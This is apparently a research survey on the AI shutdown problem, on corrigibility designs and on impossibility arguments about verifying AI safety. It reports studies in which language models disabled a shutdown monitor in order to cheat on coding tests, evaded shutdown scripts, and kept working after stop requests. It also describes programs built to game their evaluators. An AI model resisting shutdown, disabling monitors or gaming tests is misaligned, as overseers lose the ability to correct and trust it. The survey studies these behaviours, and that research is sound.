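The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $8-12q$, so the robot prefers to act at once when $q$ is above 1/3. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, it will bypass the human at any risk of error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. When the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

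$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting looks better when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track the action's value.

The method works only if the robot is already trying to serve the human, so it can't make an arbitrary goal safe. The human's decision must also be the robot's only source of information about the human's wishes. Otherwise, the robot might disable the switch, learn those wishes another way, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar problem. An agent that wants to maximize people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what produces it, might study which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. In *The Partially Observable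 Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the AI have different information, giving either one more information can make the AI defer more or less.

### No preference about running longer

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops completeness instead. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. In the running example, disabling the button lowers the value of a long history from 10 to 9 and a short one from 0 to −1. Disabling is worse at both lengths, so the agent leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It will not give up value to prevent or cause a press.

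Besides facing the money-pump objection covered in the previous section, the agent with incomplete preferences has no more reason to repair the button than the one that gets 10 for shutting down. It won't give up anything to make helpers obey shutdown commands either, because that affects only how long histories last. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

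In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to train agents with a reward function that penalizes them for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. An agent does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as it can within that length.

### Ranked rewards

Nayebi's own solution gives the agent five separate rewards, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights that keep the lower priorities from outweighing the higher ones.

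For example, let the task be worth between −10 and 10, and let the weights be 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. An agent that acts without waiting loses 86 points, because its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1. It can gain at most 85 points by doing so (44 for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 20 for the task), so the agent waits.

Nayebi proves that in one round of a game like the off-switch game, the best policy meets every requirement except inheritance, which cannot arise in a single round. Another theorem covers longer interactions and agents that create other agents. It bounds the probability of a violation even when there are errors in learning the rewards.

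The weighted sum is still a single number, so this agent is also a utility maximizer. It avoids the impossibility result because it is rewarded directly for waiting and because the one-round game has no tampering action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues for non-Archimedean utilities, which allow a strict ranking in which no amount of a lower good makes up for losing a higher one.

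Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the requirements without being beneficial, because a careless human may approve harmful actions. To guarantee that the outcome is not harmful on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* starts from almost any goal and changes how the agent earns reward. It has three steps:

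1. Let the agent refuse shutdown at no cost. Disabling the button is then a waste of effort.
2. Reward each action immediately with the long-run value it would have by the original goal if the agent refused shutdown, whether or not it does refuse. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.
3. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting shutdown.

In the running example, this changes the best choice.

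| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, refuse shutdown | 10 | $10$ |
| Leave the button, accept shutdown | 8 | $10+\delta$ |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | $9$ |
| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 9 | $9+\delta$ |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. It has no reason to provoke a press, because it gets the bonus for being willing to shut down even if nobody asks it to. It also avoids the coin problem, because if it built the arm and then refused to shut down, it would still get 0 on tails, so the arm would not raise the expected value above 5.

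Hudson proves that until the first request to shut down or change goals, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that simply pursued it. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't depend on which goal the agent has, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. Interfering with the button must also reduce the agent's reward. Hudson adds a penalty for creating other agents that resist correction, but the designers have to list the actions that would create them. The agent may also break the button as a side effect of its work, since it gets no reward for keeping the button usable.

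Hudson tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, although they still cheated in 92% of runs.

| Design | Requirements it meets | What it gives up |
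|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Obedience, and usefulness if we ignore the coin problem | Inheritance, and in some cases the bans on prevention and provocation |
| Uncertainty about human goals | No prevention and no provocation, if the human is rational enough | Obedience to people it considers unreliable, and the freedom to use any goal |
| No preference between lengths | No prevention and no provocation, if interfering costs something | Inheritance, and the use of extra time to do more |
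| Ranked rewards | All but inheritance in one round, and all five with a bounded risk of failure in longer interactions | Usefulness whenever it conflicts with a higher priority |
| Corrigibility transformation | All but inheritance, if interfering costs something | Inheritance beyond a known list of actions, and any incentive to maintain the button |

The off-switch robot and Hudson's agent both maximize expected utility and accept shutdown, which refutes the claim that no utility maximizer can. The claim that maximizers resist shutdown by default needs qualifying. It holds if the agent values continuing more than shutdown, can interfere, would lose little enough by doing so, and learns nothing relevant to its goal from the operators' decision. It remains open whether one utility function can meet all five requirements in their original sense for any normal goal.

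### Is the difficulty relevant to catastrophe?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these results give little support to fears of an AI catastrophe. The relevant question is whether an agent about to cause a catastrophe would ignore a request to stop. Self-preservation may serve many individual goals, but an agent can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. A catastrophe would also make most goals harder to achieve.

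Thorstad finds the experimental evidence limited too. In the most comprehensive study, three leading models avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs while solving math problems. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this rate to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models by telling them how to comply. None of these runs involved significant harm.

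Shutdown tests of current models measure how often a model keeps working after a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models did this in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. These results do not test the theorems, which concern agents with specified preferences. A model may keep working because it treats the request as possibly fake or as a deadline.

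Thorstad accepts Thornley's theorem about acting on a preference but questions how it applies after someone asks the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner tells it to. A shutdown request also gives the agent information. Suppose continuing is worth 10 by the agent's own goal if all goes well and −20 if it leads to disaster. If the request makes the agent 60% confident of disaster, continuing is worth $0.4\times10-0.6\times20=-8$, and the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes would also distinguish between interfering with the button before a request and after one, which contradicts one of Thornley's premises.

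This reply depends on what the agent values. An agent that cares only about winning chess games learns from the request that someone wants to stop it, but not that continuing would lose games. Thorstad acknowledges this and argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that AI systems will care as little about people as this agent does. The reply also depends on timing, because in Thorstad's model the human makes the request before the agent can touch the button, while the agent in the running example disables the button before anyone asks.

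Clark argues that even caring about human welfare may not be enough to make an agent accept shutdown. Suppose an agent's goal is the total welfare of ten million people, ten of whom control its shutdown button. Harming those ten would lower the total by only about a millionth, so the agent could raise the total by manipulating them if that helped the rest even slightly. The argument assumes that the agent is sure of its goal and sees no value in correction. Clark exempts agents that are uncertain about their goals, as in the off-switch game, and agents with incomplete preferences.

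Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). As Thorstad reconstructs it, the argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best performance in training. If the agent is patient and has many other states it could keep returning to, swapping rewards between states, as in Turner and colleagues' theorem, then shows that few of these functions favor shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalize from experience, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

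If shutdown resistance is less likely than many fear, designers may be giving up too much usefulness to prevent it. Thorstad illustrates the loss with a game in which the agent can press a button to extend play from two steps to five. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins on the board. An agent trained by the method of Cullen and colleagues chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing performance only within each length, and they acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The loss comes from making the agent neutral about length, and not every solution has this drawback. Under Hudson's assumptions, the corrigibility transformation does not reduce performance until someone asks the agent to stop.

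## Does undecidability rule out checking that an AI is safe?

Operators would depend less on a shutdown button if they could check that an AI is safe before running it. Many writers have claimed that computability theory rules out such a check. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts, and whether an AI will ever do harm looks like the same kind of question. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites such limits and concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the halting problem that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable".

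### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. "Never outputs a launch code" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" depends on the program's text, and a computer can check it by counting. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is *undecidable*, meaning that no program halts with the correct yes or no answer for every program it might examine.

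The proof starts with a program $Z$ that runs forever on every input. Assume $Z$ lacks the property (otherwise, the proof uses the opposite property), and let $G$ be a program that has it.

1. Given any program $M$ and input $w$, write a new program $N$ that first runs $M$ on $w$ and then does whatever $G$ would do.
2. If $M$ halts on $w$, $N$ behaves exactly like $G$, so it has the property.
3. If $M$ never halts on $w$, $N$ runs forever like $Z$, so it lacks the property.
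4. A program that could decide the property for every $N$ could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint of an article published in 2021, apply the same idea to harm. They treat an AI as a program $R$ that receives a description $D$ of the world and acts on the world. The AI is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm humans and allows it to run otherwise. The argument is short:

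1. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans.
2. For any program $T$ and input $I$, write a program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. This program does harm exactly if $T$ halts on $I$.
4. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem.

They apply this to superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

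The proof about harm is correct, but these assumptions are not enough to apply it to superintelligence. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also simulate any program, yet for some programs we can prove that a laptop running them will never send an email. The definition of containment also requires the strategy to allow everything harmless, so a strategy that blocked every program would prevent all harm but not count as containment.

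Whether a program can be verified depends on how that particular program is built. Most programs that people have verified could also have been written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. But Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language. They acknowledge that we use smartphones with confidence despite having no general method for predicting programs, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to superintelligence.

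### Every program or a particular one

Yampolskiy quotes a passage by Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who co-wrote the containment paper, that moves from algorithms in general to limits on verifying "a particular piece of code". This reverses the quantifiers. Turing's and Rice's theorems imply that for every checker there is a program on which it fails, but not that there is a single program on which every checker fails. As with halting, any given program trivially has a checker that is right about it.

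A safety check should also give us a reason to believe its answer, and for many programs we can find one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of containment with the undecidable busy beaver problem, which asks how much a machine of a given size can write before halting. They noted that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 machines with five states never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, determined whether each five-state machine halts, although the general problem remains undecidable.

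*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) separates what a checker can confirm from what it cannot. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a safe. Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but watching it for a finite time cannot show that it will never break the rule. A checker can therefore eventually confirm that any unsafe program is unsafe, but no checker can confirm that every safe program is safe without also approving an unsafe one. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, a checker cannot always confirm that a program follows the rule or that it breaks it. A late answer may still come, and a prompt answer to one request does not guarantee an answer to the next.

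In one example, a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can justify certifying that it will never open the safe without proving the conjecture.

A cautious checker can reject whatever it cannot prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way, and it rejects some safe programs. Every such checker must. Let $C$ be a checker that never certifies an unsafe program, and let $Q$ be a program that searches for a certificate from $C$ for its own code and does something unsafe only if it finds one. If $C$ certified $Q$, then $Q$ would be unsafe, so $C$ cannot certify $Q$. $Q$ therefore never finds a certificate, which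 makes it a safe program that $C$ fails to certify.

We have just proved that $Q$ is safe if $C$ is sound. A second sound checker could therefore accept $Q$ and everything $C$ accepts. The same construction would then produce another safe program that the second checker misses. Every sound checker misses some safe program in this way, though for any given safe program there is a sound checker that accepts it.

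Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises in a small programming language. Methods that gave a verdict only when they could prove it determined whether a program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions, and made no errors. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. Tests that ran each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while tests that ran for 128 steps missed none. We can infer little from these rates about a program that an AI has written to pass the test.

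By the standard used here, the claim that no checker can always halt and be right about every program is confirmed, but the claim that undecidability prevents us from verifying any particular AI is refuted. It is still an open question whether anyone can verify a highly capable AI against a useful definition of harm, and computability theory does not settle it.

### Systems built to be checked

Designers can choose systems that are easier to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend AIs that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation. If its input has $L$ bits, we could in principle run it on all $2^L$ inputs and have a judge program assess each output. This makes alignment decidable but not practical to check, because 1,000-bit inputs would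 require about $10^{301}$ runs.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Suppose a program takes any whole number $n$, runs another program $M$ for $n$ steps, and outputs something harmful if $M$ has halted by then and something harmless otherwise. This program always halts, but it is harmless for every $n$ exactly when $M$ never halts, so checking that it is safe is as hard as the halting problem. The argument therefore also needs a limit on the length of the input, which the neural network example includes but the paper's title leaves out.

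In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out that a language model that always halts can become part of an agent that never halts, because the agent can call it in a loop. A counter that forces the agent into a final state would restore the guarantee of halting. They add that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned, since the system may fail the check.

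Their more practical proposals avoid checking every input. One is to build systems from parts with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. Another is to filter the output, so that whenever the judge rejects an answer, the system returns a default answer that the judge accepts. The filtered system therefore always satisfies the judge, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want.

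Pérez-Acle shows that adding a time limit has a similar drawback. If the question is only whether a program opens the safe within $T$ steps, we can run it for $T$ steps and see. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a short program could run the checker on itself and, if the checker finished early, do the opposite of what it predicted within the $T$ steps.

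Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' approach covers only one fixed system at a time, while an AI that rewrites itself keeps becoming a different system. No algorithm can determine for every self-modifying system whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita therefore concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

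This conclusion repeats the mistake of inferring that a particular system cannot be checked because no method can check every system. Suppose version $k$ of a program prints the number $k$ and then replaces itself with version $k+1$. Its behavior never stops changing, but if printing numbers is harmless, a short proof shows that every version is safe. The program is not a general intelligence, so the example shows only that continual change does not by itself prevent certification.

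### Can a test recognize every improvement?

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) state the limits of their result much more carefully. They consider an AI that proposes changes to itself and an automated test that decides which to apply. Let $p$ be the current program and $q$ a proposed replacement. The true score $J(p)$ is 1 if $p$ halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A test $V(p,q)$ must always halt and either accept or reject. It is *sound* if it accepts only programs that score higher than the current one, and *complete* if it accepts every such program.

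No test is both. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code, supplies a program $q$ that runs the test on itself and does the following:

$$q(0)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } V(p,q) \text{ accepts},\\ 1 & \text{if } V(p,q) \text{ rejects}.\end{cases}$$

If the test accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement, so the test is unsound. If the test rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and the test has missed an improvement.

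The result depends on the requirement that the test always halt. For this $p$, a test that could run forever could just run $q$ and accept if $q$ output 1. It would accept every improvement and nothing else. If $q$ ran this test on itself, neither would finish, so the test would correctly not accept $q$.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed $p$ their theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a specific program that defeats a given test, a formal counterpart of an AI that games its evaluator. The argument works for any score that depends only on behavior and ranks at least one program above another.

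No search procedure can take the code of any proposal generator and return an improvement whenever the generator offers one, even though this may seem easier than judging every proposal. For any given search procedure, a generator can list a program $q$ first and the current program $p$ in every later place, where $q$ outputs 0 if the search returns $q$ and 1 otherwise. If the search returns $q$, then $q$ is no better than $p$. If the search returns $p$ or nothing, then $q$ is an improvement that the search failed to return.

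Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test flips coins, always halts, and errs with probability at most 1/3 on every pair of programs. Because it halts however the coins fall, only finitely many sequences of flips are possible for each pair. A deterministic program can try them all, calculate the exact probability that the test accepts, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete test, which the first theorem rules out.

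Hiding the test from the AI makes it harder to construct a program that defeats the test, but such a program still exists. If the test changes over time, each version has a program that defeats it. Moser and colleagues exempt tests that consult a human, because a human is not a program. The exemption would no longer hold if a program could reproduce the human's decisions.

### What time limits restore

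The guarantees hold again if the score depends only on what happens within a limit. Suppose the bounded score counts an output of 1 only if it arrives within $T$ steps, and the search considers at most $B$ proposals, with a time limit for generating each. The search can then run them all and return the first whose bounded score is higher than the current program's. It always halts, any program it returns has a higher bounded score, and it finds an improvement if one of the $B$ proposals is better and the generator produces them all in time.

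The self-referential program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search to respond to the search's decision, and that takes more than $T$ steps. The program would time out and score 0, so the search would be correct to reject it. Moser and colleagues checked the theorems about tests, search and time limits in Lean.

They also show how the bounded score can mislead without any self-reference. Suppose the starting program solves all 10 tasks, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another.

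| Updates accepted | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too slowly | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every update lowers the true score but raises the bounded score, so a test that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts it. The same construction works for any even number of tasks. After the last update, the program solves half of them in time and fails the other half.

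An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. But the construction works for any limit fixed in advance, since the slow solutions can always be made slower. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the AI adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

Moser and colleagues prove that no test for self-improvement can be both sound and complete. They do not claim that self-improvement is impossible or that useful tests cannot exist. Either property is easy to get alone, since a test can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change. A more useful sound test, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a change only if there is a proof that the change is an improvement. Such a test misses infinitely many real improvements, which may be acceptable.

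### How a survey classifies the results

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort dozens of results by the kind of obstacle involved:

- Deduction: limits on what proofs and programs can establish, including Rice's theorem and the containment argument.
- Indistinguishability: data that fit several explanations equally well.
- Induction: limits on generalizing from finite experience.
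- Tradeoffs: goals that conflict, as in Arrow's theorem about voting.
- Intractability: problems that require too much time or memory.

They also record whether each result has a proof, and the support is uneven. Rice's theorem has been proved, the claim that humans cannot interrupt an AI has been proved only under limited assumptions, and the claim that AI is uncontrollable has a less rigorous proof for "degenerate conditions".

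A "yes" in that column can depend on a condition that isn't stated. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the containment result as proved without mentioning that it concerns a method that must work for every program. They also list the unsolvability of reward corruption as proved without qualification, although an earlier section described conditions under which an agent can learn its true reward. They conclude that deductive impossibilities "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is correct for a guarantee that covers every possible system, but a designer may need a guarantee for only one system.

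They question the definition of "superhuman" in the claim that superhuman AI is unpredictable. Yampolskiy's proof of this claim uses the argument behind the Vingean principle, that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would be just as intelligent. Even if we accept this, safety does not require predicting every decision. For example, a program that blocks illegal chess moves works without predicting which legal move a stronger player will choose.

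### Five impossibilities that do not add up to one

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much broader claim that safe and highly capable AI is impossible for five independent mathematical reasons. Yao calls the argument behind them the Enumeration Paradox. We use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules for a task, but teaching a system safety would take examples that cover every rule, and providing those would require the list. The second premise is doubtful. People can label pictures of cats without being able to state a rule for recognizing them, and systems trained on some of these pictures can recognize cats in others.

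The first theorem states that the safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings, and that a search will therefore almost never find them. A network counts as safe if its safety margin is at least $\varepsilon$. Yao assumes that the margin changes continuously with the settings, but then contradicts this by claiming that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, continuity guarantees that all sufficiently small changes leave the margin above 0.1. The safe networks around it therefore have positive volume.

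Yao also reports that about 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold. Random sampling should find none if the set of safe policies has zero volume. Two later theorems, about training paths and about learning from finite data, assume that it does, so the five reasons are not independent.

Another theorem is correct but proves less than Yao needs. It shows that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which here means as hard as checking that an arbitrary logical formula is true for every combination of inputs. The proof turns each formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. Some policies are therefore very hard to verify, unless there is a fast method for checking all such formulas. Yao defends this focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good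 reason to require safety on every input, but it doesn't show that designers must build the policies that are hardest to verify.

Yao also assumes that exactly one policy is safe, and from this calculates that only one in $2^{2^m}$ policies with $m$-bit inputs is safe. If safety instead required a particular yes-or-no answer to just one input, half of all policies would be safe. Training does not pick policies at random, so neither fraction is the probability that training produces a safe one.

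The last theorem claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can make safe. Yao constructs a policy that does the opposite of what each technique would produce from a safe starting policy. But a technique can change the policy it receives, so a technique that discards that policy and always returns the same safe one succeeds for every policy. Such a technique would be useless in practice, but the theorem does not require techniques to preserve usefulness.

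## Errors in the proofs, and what computer checking catches

A careful reader can see that the assumptions of Yao's first theorem contradict each other. Other mistakes are harder to find, because people can believe a proof they wrote, and their experiments can agree with it, even though one of its steps is false. This happened in 2025 with a theorem by John Wentworth and David Lorell, whose argument about incomplete preferences appeared in an earlier section. The theorem is an existence claim rather than an impossibility claim. Its published proof was found to contain an error, and a computer has since checked a new proof.

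### Summarizing what two observations share

Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Once you know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help you predict whether you have goosebumps. You can also estimate the temperature about as well from either observation as from both. The temperature is then a *natural latent*, a variable that accounts for everything two observations have in common and that you can estimate from either one alone. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with different internal concepts can translate natural latents into each other's terms, and that no other variables are guaranteed to be translatable without further constraints.

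The definition allows for small errors. Let $H(A\mid B)$ be the average uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains after learning $B$, and let $I(A;B\mid C)$ be the information $A$ gives about $B$ when we already know $C$. For observations $X$ and $Y$ and a latent $\Lambda$, the *mediation error* is $I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)$, the information $X$ and $Y$ share once we know $\Lambda$. The two *redundancy errors* are $I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)$ and $I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)$, the information each observation gives about $\Lambda$ when we already know the other.

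The exact temperature is a *stochastic* natural latent, because neither the mirror nor your skin determines it. For a *deterministic* natural latent, the redundancy errors are $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid Y)$, so each observation must nearly determine the latent. If mirrors fog and goosebumps appear at about the same temperatures, then whether the temperature is in that range is a deterministic natural latent. Deterministic latents are easier to work with. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that they are approximately unique, whereas we can add any amount of irrelevant noise to a stochastic one.

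Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. On April 21, 2025, they offered \$500 for a proof.

### A proof with a constant of 9

They published their own proof on August 22, 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They argued that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most $\varepsilon$, then some deterministic latent has errors of at most about $9\varepsilon$.

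The proof begins by *resampling* the latent, which means drawing a new value from its distribution given $Y$. Since the new latent depends on $Y$ alone, one redundancy error is zero. We then improve the latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Then any two values of the latent that can occur with the same $Y$ lead to the same predictions about $X$, so we can merge them without increasing any error. Once all such values are merged, $Y$ determines the latent.

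This works only if resampling keeps the other errors small, which was the subject of a companion post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The errors defined above are examples of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution $Q$ approximates a distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence does not behave like a distance. Two small divergences in a row can add up to a large one, so the post took a detour:

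1. Replace the latent with a blank most of the time. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so any counterexample would yield another with tiny errors. It is therefore enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. When the errors are tiny, KL divergence is about twice the squared distance between $\sqrt P$ and $\sqrt Q$, treated as points in ordinary space.
3. Three steps, each no longer than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, connect the distributions we want to compare. The whole path is at most $3\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ long, and twice its square is $9\varepsilon$.

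In mid-October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that step 2 is wrong. The approximation requires the *ratio* of the two probabilities to be close to 1, and the shrinking in step 1 leaves some ratios unchanged. For example, suppose an event has probability 0.001 under $P$ and 0.00001 under $Q$. The KL divergence is about 0.0036, but twice the squared distance is only about 0.0016. If we make the event a thousand times rarer under both, both figures shrink a thousandfold too, so the first is still more than twice the second.

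Gillen and Harwood also posted a counterexample in the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In it, resampling raised the error to more than 10 times its original size. They soon found examples in which the ratio grows without limit, so the claim about resampling fails whatever constant is used. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

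Numerical experiments had misled everyone involved. Wentworth and Lorell's search had suggested that the true constant was about 8, comfortably below 9. They had also found cases with nearly all the probability on one outcome that broke the bound, but had attributed them to numerical error. Either Gillen or Harwood spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before doubting the proof. They settled the question by switching to higher-precision software.

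The counterexample refuted the claim about resampling but not the theorem. Gillen and Harwood searched for a stochastic latent that no deterministic latent could nearly match, but they found none. The best deterministic latent always had errors within a factor of about 2 of the stochastic latent's. The theorem had gone from proved to open, but its supporters still expected it to be true.

### A substitute, then a new proof

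On October 31, 2025, Lorell published a version of the resampling result that replaces KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Its square root is a true distance, so the proof can add up steps without an approximation. If the original redundancy errors are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ and the mediation error is $\varepsilon_m$, the resampled latent has one redundancy error of zero, and its other errors are at most

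$$(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2})^2\quad\text{and}\quad(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_m})^2.$$

If all three original errors are 0.01, both bounds are 0.09, which is again a factor of 9. But Lorell was unsure whether this was the right way to measure error. The result also replaced only the resampling step, and the theorem about deterministic latents still had no proof.

Lorell announced one on August 11, 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It uses the original measure of error and is written in Lean, the proof checker that also verified the results on program cooperation and self-improvement in earlier sections. It shows that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any $X$ and $Y$ with finitely many values and any latent $\Lambda$, some function $f$ of $X$ and $Y$ satisfies

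$$I(X;Y\mid f)+H(f\mid X)+H(f\mid Y)\;\le\;C\,\big[I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)+I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)\big].$$

The proof gives $C=1771$. Lorell did not write it out in prose because the argument was too ugly to present.

Another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, which reported a similar result with a large constant. When the researcher asked it to formalize its proof in Lean, it found and repaired flaws dozens of times. After a week of this, the researcher gave up, unable to tell how much of the proof was correct.

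Later in 2026, contributors lowered the constant to 698, then to 96 and then to below 7. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the best possible value was about 1.838. Another contributor showed that it is at least 1.948, and the lower bound has since risen above 2, so Gillen and Harwood's estimate of a factor of 2 was also slightly too low.

### A stronger version that fails

Because the theorem adds the errors, the deterministic latent can do better on mediation and worse on redundancy than the stochastic one. One researcher wanted to rule this out with a stronger version, which requires the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one and at most a constant times as much redundancy error. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to the stronger version that we can check by hand.

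Let $X$ be a fair bit, and let $Y$ be a copy of $X$ that is flipped with probability 0.1. The latent $\Lambda$ reveals $X$ with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank. Someone who sees $Y$ still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about $X$, so the two bits share 0.531 bits of information. $\Lambda$ is blank 90% of the time, so the mediation error is $0.9\times0.531=0.478$. $\Lambda$ gives someone who knows $Y$ the missing 0.469 bits 10% of the time, so one redundancy error is $0.1\times0.469=0.047$. The other redundancy error is zero because $\Lambda$ depends only on $X$.

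| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals $X$ with probability 0.1 | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of $X$ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

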